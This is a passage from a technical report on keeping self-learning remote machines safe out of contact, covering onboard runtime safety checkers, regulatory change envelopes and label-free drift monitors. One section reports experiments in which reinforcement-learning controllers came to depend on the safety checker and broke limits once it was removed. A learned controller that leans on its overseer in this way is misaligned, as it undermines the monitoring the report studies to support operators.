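The estimate informed a second decision once the vehicle was in Antarctica. Brito and Griffiths (2009) report in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* that after three successful science missions, the vehicle hit the ice 55 km inside the cavity but returned. It had also found a ridge about 300 metres high, which the scientists wanted to explore in two more missions. Three of the centre's own experts judged that the collision had carried a 58% chance of losing the vehicle. The researchers added this to the model and estimated a 5% risk of loss for each new mission, or 9% for the two. The director approved both missions, and they succeeded after a short test run.

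The figure of 9% depends on how the distances are counted. The updated model gives the chance of loss by distance x, in kilometres, as F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/3055)^0.5716). If the vehicle survives the monitored distance y, its chance of loss before the mission ends at x is (F(x) − F(y)) / (1 − F(y)). With y at 48 km and x at 100 km, this gives the reported 5%. If the vehicle instead travels 100 km under the ice after the monitored 48 km, x is 148 km, and the risk rises to about 8% per mission and 15% for the two. The first of the new missions covered 157 km, about 110 km of it under ice. Even 15% would have been below the 20% limit for the full campaign, so the decision may well have been the same. The vehicle's return doesn't show which estimate was better, since it would probably have come back under either.

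The centre used expert judgment again in a 2014 workshop on Autosub Long Range, according to *Reliability Case Notes No. 9. Autosub Long Range risk assessment report* (Brito, 2015). *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations* (Loh, Brito and colleagues, 2023) points out that such studies concentrate on the equipment and neglect organisational factors. Human error accounted for about a tenth of Autosub3's recorded faults.

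The method would be harder to use with an adaptive vehicle, because the vehicle's fault history would come from earlier versions of its model. Experts could still judge mechanical faults this way, but for faults in the learned controller they would need to know which version had been running and whether the current one has the same weakness. Operators could still use the director's approach by setting an acceptable risk first, then scaling back the mission or limiting how much the machine can change until the estimated risk is within that limit.

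### Rules for changes approved in advance

A regulator normally approves a product in the form that its maker tested. The European Union's AI Act allows for later changes through its definition of a "substantial modification", which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. A change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose, and the developer did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets those requirements.

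Article 43 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the developer specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Article 15 also requires developers to limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into what a system learns from.

The approval documents could include a change envelope, which limits how the system may change, and the test that each update must pass. The software on board would have to reject any change outside the envelope, because nobody could reassess the system before the next contact.

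These obligations do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The amendments took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products covered by certain EU safety laws.

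Many of the machines most often out of contact may be exempt from these rules. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those built and put into service solely for scientific research. A research vehicle like Autosub3 could well qualify for the research exemption, but a commercial inspection robot probably would not.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed model for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Its guidance on such plans for AI, first finalised in December 2024, calls for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan does not need a new submission for each change. Developers of remote machines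 could borrow this structure. However, a device manufacturer can usually examine test results before it releases an update, while a machine that learns during a contact gap would have to run the tests and apply the pass mark by itself.

Aviation rules are more restrictive. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission must take them into account in rules for sectors such as aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's machine learning guidance of March 2024 covers only models that are frozen at approval, so it offers no route to approval for an aircraft controller that keeps learning in flight.

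## Checking actions against safety limits on board

An adaptive system can change between contacts until its earlier tests no longer apply, so it needs a safeguard that works whichever model is running. Runtime assurance uses independent onboard software to check each action a controller proposes and override the unsafe ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that such a checker deals with the vehicle's motion and ignores how the controller works, so engineers don't need to verify the checker again when the controller changes. One checker could therefore cover every version of a model that updates itself between contacts.

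The 2026 CubeSat flight ran its checker only in shadow mode, so the clearest example of a checker taking control comes from fighter aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona and couldn't respond to an instructor shouting over the radio. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system was guarding against a human pilot's mistakes, but the same method applies to a learning machine.

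### From a proposed action to a permitted one

Suppose an underwater vehicle is descending at 1 m/s and must stay at least 10 metres above the seabed. It can brake at 0.05 m/s² and takes two seconds to react. Several times a second, its checker goes through four steps:

1. Read the state, which here means the height above the seabed and the speed of descent.
2. Predict where the proposed action would leave the vehicle a moment later, and whether it could still brake in time from there.
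3. Compare the prediction with the limits.
4. Pass the action on if it is safe, and otherwise modify or replace it.

The height at which the checker must intervene is the sum of the required clearance m, the distance the vehicle covers while reacting, and the distance it needs to brake:

d = m + vt + v²/2a

With the figures above, this is 10 + 2 + 10, or 22 metres.

The second step is necessary because a vehicle can be within its limits but already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, but has not hit anything yet. Similarly, the underwater vehicle at 15 metres still has the required 10 metres of clearance, but it needs 12 metres to stop. Engineers therefore work with a smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking the limit. The checker must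 make sure that a vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it, a property called forward invariance.

### Switching to a backup or adjusting the command

The older approach, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. It pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple backup that they can, and a switch transfers control to the backup when the system nears danger. On the F-16, the backup is a single manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up.

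ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269, turns this approach into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody has verified to aviation standards. Trusted parts surround this function: an input manager that checks sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch, and at least one recovery function. *ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's drafting by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that these parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed.

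The standard could matter for adaptive systems because ASTM lists as a benefit that developers can keep redesigning the complex function after the first certification. The European guidance, by contrast, covers only frozen models. However, following the standard doesn't by itself win approval from an aviation authority. One of the draft's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. Another comes from an experimental aircraft that one of the draft's contributors had flown over two decades, with a neural network that learned how the real aircraft differed from the design model. So there is some flight experience with a controller that was learning, but a human safety pilot was ready to take over whenever it misbehaved, and a machine that is out of contact has no such pilot.

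If the backup controller returns control to the learned model as soon as the danger passes, the model may cause the same danger again, and repeated switching may wear out the vehicle's actuators. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the vehicle is well clear of the danger, as on the F-16. Some systems keep the backup in control until a person resets them. With a contact gap of 72 hours, a vehicle with such a system could lose almost three days of work to a false alarm in the first hour.

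A filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its command as little as the limits require. The result is smoother, but the filter takes more computing and needs access to the low-level commands. It doesn't have that access when the model only picks destinations or orientations and ordinary software works out the thrust. In their CubeSat paper, Hobbs and colleagues note that a checker at this higher level can only switch controllers or alter a controller's goal. Both methods tend to intervene earlier than necessary, and neither can directly enforce limits on quantities such as torque.

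### Limits as formulas and limits as forecasts

The seabed limit is a formula, which the checker can evaluate almost instantly. Such formulas are hard to find for a vehicle that can move and turn in every direction near irregular ice. The ones engineers do find may cover only a small part of what is safe, forcing the vehicle to avoid a lot of harmless water.

Alternatively, the checker can simulate a brief period of the proposed action followed by the backup manoeuvre. It allows the action only if the whole path stays within the limits and ends in a state the vehicle can maintain, such as a car at rest or a fixed-wing aircraft circling over clear ground. The system that proposes the backup manoeuvre doesn't have to be trustworthy, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed the check. Designers could therefore use a learned model for this task.

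*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this kind of checker on a spacecraft simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a physical platform that rotates freely. A person used a joystick to give commands that could break a limit on where the platform pointed. Because disturbances could push the platform off its predicted path, the software calculated a region certain to contain every position it could reach. It passed a command only if that entire region stayed within the limit and ended inside a set of states that the team had already proved safe. Each check took about one millisecond, well within the roughly 100 milliseconds between controller updates. The experiment did not test the checker with a model that was learning.

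Forecasts are easy to adapt to change because engineers can update the simulation without deriving a new formula. But prediction errors grow with the length of the path, and a simulation checks only separate points along it. If a vehicle moves at 0.7 m/s and the simulation checks one point every ten seconds, a ridge of ice five metres wide could fit between two points. Spacing the points more closely reduces this risk but requires more computing.

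### Finding the nearest safe command

Most filters rely on a control barrier function. This is a number, h(x), that software calculates from the vehicle's state x. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x,u) ≥ −γh(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command and γ is a positive constant. When the vehicle has plenty of room, its margin may shrink quickly. As the margin gets smaller it has to shrink more slowly, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. To count as a control barrier function, h must also leave at least one available command that meets the condition everywhere in the safe set.

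The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to ḣ(x,u) ≥ −γh(x)

For many vehicles, acceleration varies in proportion to the command. This makes the problem a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve fast enough to control the vehicle.

For the underwater vehicle, leaving out the reaction time, the function is

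h = z − 10 − v²/2a

where z is the height above the seabed. If u is the downward acceleration, the condition becomes u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). With γ at 0.1 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the vehicle may hold its speed at 30 metres but not increase it. If it is still descending at 1 m/s at 25 metres, it must brake at half strength (0.025 m/s²), and at 20 metres it must brake fully. A learned controller that tried to speed up at 25 metres would find its command replaced by half braking. If it had already chosen to brake harder than that, the filter would change nothing. With γ at 0.2, the filter would not require any braking until 25 metres, but would then have to increase it more sharply.

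The function has to include the braking term. With h = z − 10 alone, h would change at a rate of −v, and a thruster cannot change the speed instantly. Close to the limit, no command would satisfy the condition, however strong the thrusters were.

### Rules about sequences of events

Some rules concern the order or timing of events. A vehicle that collects water samples might have to close a valve within five seconds of the command, for example. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic:

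□(command → ◇[0,5] closed)

The square means "at every moment", and ◇[0,5] means "at some point in the next five seconds". Checking rules like this while a system runs is called runtime verification.

Two tools that NASA researchers helped develop check actions against safety limits on flight computers. R2U2 checks rules with time limits, either as software or on a reprogrammable chip that reads the vehicle's data without interfering with the vehicle. Copilot turns rules written in a high-level language into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and runs in predictable time. If a valve must close within five seconds of a command, for example, a monitor only has to start a timer at each command and report a violation if the timer runs out before the valve closes.

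The monitor cannot determine whether the valve will comply with the rule until the count ends, so a rule about the future may reveal a failure too late to prevent it. Rules about the past can block an action in advance. For example, designers could forbid the vehicle to go below 30 metres unless its altimeter has given a valid reading in the last three seconds. They could write parts of the change envelope the same way, such as requiring an updated model to stay 200 metres from the ice until operators approve it. The monitor only produces a verdict, so designers have to connect that verdict to a response, such as switching to the backup.

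### When the vehicle no longer matches its limits

If marine growth fouls the underwater vehicle's thrusters and halves their braking, to 0.025 m/s², the checker still intervenes at 22 metres, as designed. The vehicle travels two metres while reacting and 20 while braking, so it passes the 10-metre limit at 0.7 m/s and stops just as it reaches the seabed. With slightly more fouling, braking falls to 0.02 m/s² and the vehicle hits the seabed at about 0.45 m/s, even though the checker again works as designed.

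The figure of 22 metres looks like a rule about the seabed, but 10 of those metres depend on how well the thrusters worked when engineers measured them. Any limit that rests on a model of the vehicle can drift as the vehicle changes, even if nobody touches the software. Smaller errors have similar effects:

| What is wrong | True height when the checker intervenes | Distance needed to stop | Closest approach |
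|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 m | 12 m | 10 m |
| Reaction takes 4 seconds | 22 m | 14 m | 8 m |
| Braking is down by a quarter | 22 m | 15.3 m | 6.7 m |
| Altimeter reads 5 m too high | 17 m | 12 m | 5 m |
| Braking is down by half | 22 m | 22 m | 0 m |

Errors add up. If the altimeter read five metres too high and the craft lost a quarter of its braking, less than two metres of margin would remain.

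An adaptive controller can make this kind of drift harder to notice. If it learns to brake earlier as the thrusters weaken, the vehicle keeps performing well and the checker rarely has to act. But the checker still relies on the old braking figure, and nobody finds out until the controller makes a mistake and the checker has to stop the vehicle.

Designers can instead base the limit on the weakest braking they expect. If that is 0.025 m/s², the checker has to intervene at 32 metres when the vehicle descends at 1 m/s. The vehicle can still work close to the seabed, but more slowly. At 12 metres, its safe speed of descent would fall by about a quarter, from 0.36 m/s to 0.27 m/s.

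The vehicle could also test its brakes in deep water and update its braking figure itself. This conflicts with the rule that a machine must not change its own safety limits, unless the update can only make them stricter. Designers could let the vehicle lower the figure on its own but require human approval to raise it. A faulty test might then make the vehicle too cautious until the next contact, but it could not bring the vehicle closer to the seabed.

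### Bad readings, conflicts and excessive caution

A checker needs reliable inputs as well as a correct formula, as the altimeter in the table shows. F3269 requires the input manager to reject impossible values and to test whether the readings agree. If the depth gauge shows that a vehicle has sunk five metres over flat ground, the altimeter reading should have fallen by about five metres too. The comparison is less useful over rough terrain, because a ridge or a trench can produce the same mismatch as a broken sensor. The checker also needs a source of information that the learned controller cannot corrupt. If the controller and the checker both use a neural network's estimate of the distance to the ice from camera images, a single error in that estimate will make both fail.

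When a sensor fails, any action by the checker can be dangerous. An F-16's collision system could respond to a faulty navigation system by rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling towards the ground, so it does not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot continues without it. On a remote machine, shutting off the checker this way would leave the learned controller unchecked, so designers should make the controller give up control as soon as its checker stops working.

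A checker also does nothing about dangers that nobody listed. F3269 deals with part of this problem by requiring designers to work out the system's coverage:

coverage = (all states some recovery function can handle) ∩ (all states some monitor can judge)

The symbol ∩ means that both must be true. A vehicle whose sonar points only forwards and down has no coverage against ice above it, even if it has a perfect manoeuvre for escaping it. The standard allows operation only within the coverage. This is hard to guarantee on an exploratory mission, because the vehicle may meet conditions that nobody included in the calculation.

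Limits can also conflict. A vehicle that has to stay 10 metres above the seabed and 10 metres below the ice cannot meet both limits in a passage 18 metres high. A filter would find no permitted command, so it needs a backup. F3269 requires software that chooses one recovery when several monitors trigger different recoveries. Hobbs and colleagues describe a research aircraft system that deals with the most serious danger first, as a human pilot would. It might leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. The alternative is to design the recoveries together so that each takes account of the others' limits, but this takes longer and costs much more.

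Every design that relies on a backup needs one that is safe where the machine is operating. In a German cargo-drone project, one of the examples in the draft standard, the system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down before it can reach a populated area. Under an ice shelf, a vehicle that ends its mission may be lost. Stopping above the seabed helps only if the vehicle can then hold its depth.

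Excessive caution also causes problems. The F-16 system's designers ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. On a remote machine, no one can switch off the checker, so false alarms keep wasting time until contact resumes. They can also distort learning, because a model kept away from steep ground collects no experience there.

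Many harms cannot be expressed as a formula that an onboard check could use. Safety limits, like a list of forbidden actions, also cannot make a machine do useful work. A vehicle that circled in open water for three days would satisfy every limit in this section but bring back nothing useful.

### Learners that come to depend on the checker

If the checker is active while a model learns, the model may never learn to stay safe by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train 880 models to balance a pendulum or dock two spacecraft (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training...*, 2022). They varied the type of checker and how the training used it, then froze each model and tested it with the checker on and off. A docking succeeded if the spacecraft came within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 m/s.

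The table gives the results for one learning algorithm and a Simplex checker that used forecasts. Some models lost a little reward during training whenever the checker intervened.

| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with checker | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

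A model can become dependent on the checker because the checker acts like part of the environment. If the model earns the same reward whether it slows down or the checker slows it, training gives it no reason to learn to slow down. A penalty provides that reason, and it made dependence less likely in the researchers' experiments. Some models became dependent and others did not, even when they differed only in the random numbers used in training, so testing one trained model is weak evidence about another. The pendulum models in the same comparison did equally well with and without the checker.

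Success rates can also hide a model's dependence on the checker. Models trained with a checker that used formulas, and with no penalty, docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the checker and 83% without it. But without it they broke the safety limits about 155 times in runs that averaged 230 steps, while models trained with the penalty broke them about once. Operators therefore need to count violations as well as completed tasks.

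How the training software records an intervention also affects training. In one arrangement, the software stored the checker's corrected command as if the model had chosen it. None of the models trained this way, with the same algorithm and formula-based checker, ever docked. The researchers think frequent corrections near the limits kept the models from exploring alternatives.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports benefits from training models with a checker. The models had to choose each control action and how long to wait before the next. On three control tasks, removing the checker and its penalty cut the average wait by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The comparison does not show how models trained with the checker would have performed without it, so the benefits could reflect better learning, dependence on the checker, or both. Lu and colleagues similarly note that when spacecraft combine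 learned and conventional control, the reported performance is that of the whole system, not the learned policy alone.

Dependence on the checker does little harm while the checker works and its limits are accurate. But a model that relies on the checker to stop it will often bring the vehicle to the edge of the safe set, where an error in the braking figure does the most damage. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable method overall was to train without a checker and penalise violations. This is practical in simulation, where crashes do no damage, but a machine that learns during a mission has to keep its checker on. Designers can also penalise the model during the mission when the checker intervenes, and operators can ask for a count of interventions in the telemetry. A rising count may mean that the model has begun to rely on the checker, but it could also mean that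 the vehicle has entered more difficult terrain.

### What a proof of safety assumes

Engineers can prove mathematically that a filter will keep a vehicle inside its safe set forever, whatever the learned controller proposes. The proof for the underwater vehicle would assume that:

- it starts inside the safe set;
- its readings of height and speed are accurate, or wrong by no more than a stated amount;
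- its thrusters can deliver the braking in the formula;
- currents and other disturbances stay within stated bounds;
- the checker finishes on time and its command reaches the thrusters;
- the software and the computer carry out the calculation correctly.

Abate and colleagues' proof holds only while disturbances stay within the range they chose. A wider range covers more conditions but shrinks the safe set. A proof about the algorithm also doesn't rule out programming mistakes or memory errors caused by radiation.

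Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second checker would need a third, so they favour parts simple enough to verify one at a time. Each part comes with a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, and one part's guarantee becomes an assumption for the next. If the altimeter's maker guarantees readings within one metre, the checker can allow for that error by intervening at 23 metres instead of 22.

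Such a proof still holds when the learned controller changes, because it assumes nothing about the controller. It no longer applies if the thrusters weaken or the altimeter drifts, and the checker will not detect this unless designers have given it a way to measure such changes.

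## Detecting drift when no one can label the data

Drift is any change over time in the inputs, the vehicle or the model that makes past tests a poor guide to present behaviour. One example is a weakened thruster, which a safety checker cannot detect by itself. Engineers on the ground usually look for drift by comparing a model's outputs with correct labels. Nobody can supply those labels during a contact gap, so a performance monitor has to work with what the machine can measure.

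### Four things that can change

| What changes | Example | Can software detect it without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A low Sun lengthens the shadows in a rover's pictures | Yes, by comparing recent inputs with stored ones |
| The relation between inputs and right answers | Ground that looks the same as before is now soft | No, unless the machine later measures the outcome |
| The vehicle | Marine growth fouls a thruster | Usually, by comparing commands with the resulting motion |
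| The model | Hundreds of updates over flat seabed spoil its judgement of ridges | Partly, by running it on stored examples that people have already labelled |

In the first row, P(x), the mix of inputs x, changes, while P(y|x), the chance that y is the right answer given x, stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift or virtual drift. In *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations*, Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues (2025) point out that operators often cannot collect fully representative training data until a spacecraft is working in orbit. The inputs may therefore already differ from the training data on the first day of operation.

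Real drift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(y|x). Suppose a rover's model labels smooth grey ground as firm with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time. The rover then enters a valley where ground that looks exactly the same is firm only 40% of the time. The model receives the same pictures as before, so its confidence stays the same, as does any other number calculated from the pictures. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test in two domains, in which pure concept drift produced exactly zero change in every label-free measure. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that no summary of such scores can detect this drift better than chance. That paper is about ranking company shares, but the argument would apply equally to pictures of the ground.

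In practice the valley would probably look a little different too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this mixture drift, and software can detect it from the change in the inputs.

A moving machine can also sometimes check its own classifications, unlike software that only sorts pictures. When the rover drives onto the grey ground, it can measure how much its wheels slip. This supplies a label a few seconds late, but only for ground the rover crosses. If the model wrongly labels firm ground as soft, the rover avoids it and never takes the measurement that would reveal the mistake.

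Changes in the vehicle are easier to detect because the machine has a record of its commands. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated underwater vehicle with six thrusters. A neural network, which did not learn during the missions, compared the control commands with each thruster's speed and estimated which thruster had weakened and by how much. A second program measured how well the case matched labelled examples from earlier runs, and the vehicle redistributed its thrust only if the match was good enough.

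Learning can itself make a model worse. In *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning*, De Canio, Semola and De Caro (2025) updated forecasting models on the ground every month, using recorded satellite telemetry. They trained on the first three weeks of each month and tested on the last. Models updated with only the current month's data had three to four times the squared error of models retrained on the whole history. Adding a sample of older data removed most or all of the difference.

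### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects a small, lasting shift in one signal, such as the current a thruster draws at a given speed. Engineers first measure the signal's normal mean and standard deviation. On board, software converts each reading into z, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, and keeps a running total:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

The method raises an alarm when its running total, C, exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance, k, pulls the total back towards zero while the signal is normal, and its best value is half the shift engineers want to detect. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long normal period does not offset a later shift. With k at 0.5, readings of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6 bring the total to 0.7, 1.1 and 2.2, although none would be remarkable alone. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects downward shifts.

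In the lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) gives an example with 20 samples whose mean rises by about 0.45 standard deviations at the eleventh. Testing each sample separately, with limits at three standard deviations, missed the shift. A CUSUM raised an alarm at the thirteenth sample. This was lucky, since a CUSUM with those settings takes about 22 samples on average to detect a shift of that size.

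A CUSUM also estimates when the change began, taking the first reading after the total was last at zero. In the same example, this would be the eighth sample, which is three samples too early. Operators need this estimate to choose a checkpoint from before the drift began, so they should allow for such errors.

### The false-alarm budget

Suppose a vehicle records one reading every ten minutes for 14 days, or 2,016 readings. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, set out a standard approximation for how often a one-sided CUSUM raises an alarm. With b = h + 1.166, the average number of readings between false alarms is

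(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k²

and the average number needed to detect a shift of δ standard deviations is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / 2Δ², where Δ = δ − k

With the allowance at 0.5, this gives:

| Threshold | Readings between false alarms | False alarms per gap | Readings to detect a one-deviation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 940 | About 2 | About 10 (1.7 hours) |
| 10.4 | About 200,000 | About 0.01 | About 21 (3.5 hours) |

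Doubling the threshold makes false alarms about 200 times rarer but only doubles the delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the general rule that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only linearly. Over a two-week gap in contact, it is usually worth waiting another two hours to avoid two false alarms that nobody is there to dismiss. That wait is too long for a fault that could sink the vehicle in an hour, so the safety checker has to handle such faults instead.

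Each added signal increases the number of false alarms. A machine that monitors 58 signals for shifts in both directions keeps 116 running totals. If the signals are independent, a threshold of 5 produces about 250 false alarms per gap, or one every 80 minutes. A threshold of 10.4 still produces about one per gap. To return to one false alarm in 100 gaps, engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 15, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 30 readings, or five hours. Signals on a real vehicle are often correlated, so false alarms tend to arrive in bursts.

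Correlation between successive readings is a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that each reading is independent of the last. A battery that is slightly warm now will probably still be slightly warm in ten minutes. Bourazas considers a CUSUM designed to average 200 readings between false alarms. If half of each deviation carries over into the next reading, that average falls to 38.

The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors, which are nearly independent. But the predictions also adjust to a lasting shift, which removes much of it from the errors. With the same carry-over of one half, a shift of one standard deviation in the signal becomes a shift of only about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors. At a threshold of 10.4, detection takes about 80 readings instead of 21. Adjusting the allowance and threshold to suit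 the smaller shift reduces this to about 56 readings, or more than nine hours.

Engineers can also set the threshold by simulation, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* proposes for hospitals. They would generate many normal sequences of 2,016 readings, record the highest total that each reaches, and choose a threshold that only 1% of the sequences exceed. Sequences cut from real telemetry would include the correlations, but 100 separate two-week sequences would require almost four years of data.

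### Comparing two sets of data

A picture contains millions of numbers, and a change may show only in how they combine. Monitors therefore often use features, the much smaller set of numbers that a neural network calculates in its inner layers before it produces an output. A two-sample test compares the features of recent inputs with those of a stored reference set. One common measure is the energy distance:

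E = 2·mean‖r − s‖ − mean‖r − r′‖ − mean‖s − s′‖

Here r and r′ are drawn from the reference set, and s and s′ from the recent inputs. The first term measures how far apart the two sets are, and the others subtract the spread within each. If the sets are alike, E is close to zero.

To decide whether E is too large to be chance, the software pools the two sets, deals them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and calculates E again. It repeats this many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one. Suppose the reference values are 1, 2 and 3, and the recent ones are 4, 5 and 6. E is about 4.2, and two of the 20 ways to split six values into two groups of three give a value that large. Chance alone would produce this result 10% of the time, so when the sets are this small, they are weak evidence of drift even if they don't overlap at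 all.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare telemetry from two European satellites. None of 200 random splits matched the real distance, so the chance of such a result from identical sources was below 0.5%. That is convincing for a single comparison, but a monitor that ran the test hourly would make 336 comparisons in a 14-day gap and, at a 0.5% limit, average 1.7 false alarms. Reducing that to one false alarm in 100 gaps requires a limit of about 0.003% per test, which takes more than 33,000 random splits each time. Testing once a day reduces the number of splits per test to about 1,400 but can delay detection by up to a day.

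Random splitting also assumes that the readings are independent. When they are not, shuffling whole blocks of consecutive readings, such as an hour at a time, can reduce the problem. On an adaptive system, designers should calculate the features with a frozen copy of the model, because features from a model that is still learning change with every update even when the inputs do not.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

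Many input changes do no harm, and a two-sample test cannot distinguish them from harmful ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises a model's expected error too far above its normal level. Without labels, software has to estimate that error indirectly.

One method uses the model's confidence. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) describes average thresholded confidence, which works in two steps. Engineers use labelled examples to find a confidence level t such that the share of examples above t equals the model's accuracy. On new data, the estimated accuracy is the share of inputs above the same t:

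estimated accuracy = (inputs with confidence above t) / (all inputs)

If a model gets 920 of 1,000 labelled pictures right, engineers set the threshold t just above the 80 lowest confidence scores. If only 800 of the next 1,000 unlabelled pictures score above t, the estimated accuracy falls from 92% to 80%.

The estimate is useful only if confidence is still related to accuracy. In the valley of soft grey ground, the estimate would stay at 90% while true accuracy was 40%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A model that trains on its own guesses may become more confident whether or not they are right, so t has to be set again for each version using stored labelled examples.

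Another method measures how often two models disagree. Suppose that two models answer yes-or-no questions, that each is wrong with probability e (below one half), and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, so the disagreement rate is D = 2e(1 − e), which gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

The rate at which two models disagree can be used to estimate how often they are wrong, without any labels. Suppose both models sort pictures into two classes, have the same error rate and make mistakes independently. If they disagree on 18% of pictures, each is wrong on about 10%. But models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of pictures and half of those errors are shared, they disagree on only 10%, and the same calculation puts the error rate at about 5%. Designers can make the estimate more reliable by using models with different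 training data or different sensors.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used both agreement between models and logical rules. For example, a patch of ground cannot be both bare rock and deep sand, so if one model labels it rock and another labels it sand, at least one is wrong. On four real data sets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. D3M, a disagreement-based monitor from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), does not need the training data once the model is in use, so it could suit a machine with little storage. Its guarantee that it will detect harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones depends on assumptions about how the data changes.

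Most of this work concerns frozen models. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the mathematics to a classifier that keeps updating itself on unlabelled data. The monitor estimates the overall error of all the versions since deployment, with a margin of uncertainty. It raises an alarm when the lowest plausible value exceeds the highest plausible error of the original model. The method assumes that inputs are independent, but successive pictures from a moving vehicle are not. It can also react slowly to a late failure if it averages over the whole period. For example, a model with a 10% error rate for 13 days and 50% on the fourteenth has an average error of only about 13%.

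Designers should use both input comparisons and accuracy estimates, because the two can give different results, as they did on the CubeSat flown by Hobbs and colleagues.

### Fixed and adapting references

All these detectors compare current behaviour with a record of normal behaviour. If that record updates along with the model, a slow enough change can go undetected, because each day resembles the day before.

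Suppose a sensor drifts by 0.002 standard deviations per reading, which adds up to four standard deviations over the 14-day gap. If the CUSUM's mean is the average of the previous day's 144 readings, it lags behind the signal by about 0.15 standard deviations. That lag is well below the allowance of 0.5, so the total keeps falling back to zero. With a threshold of 10.4, the monitor has about a 13% chance of raising an alarm during the gap. With a fixed mean, the same CUSUM would raise an alarm after about two and a half days.

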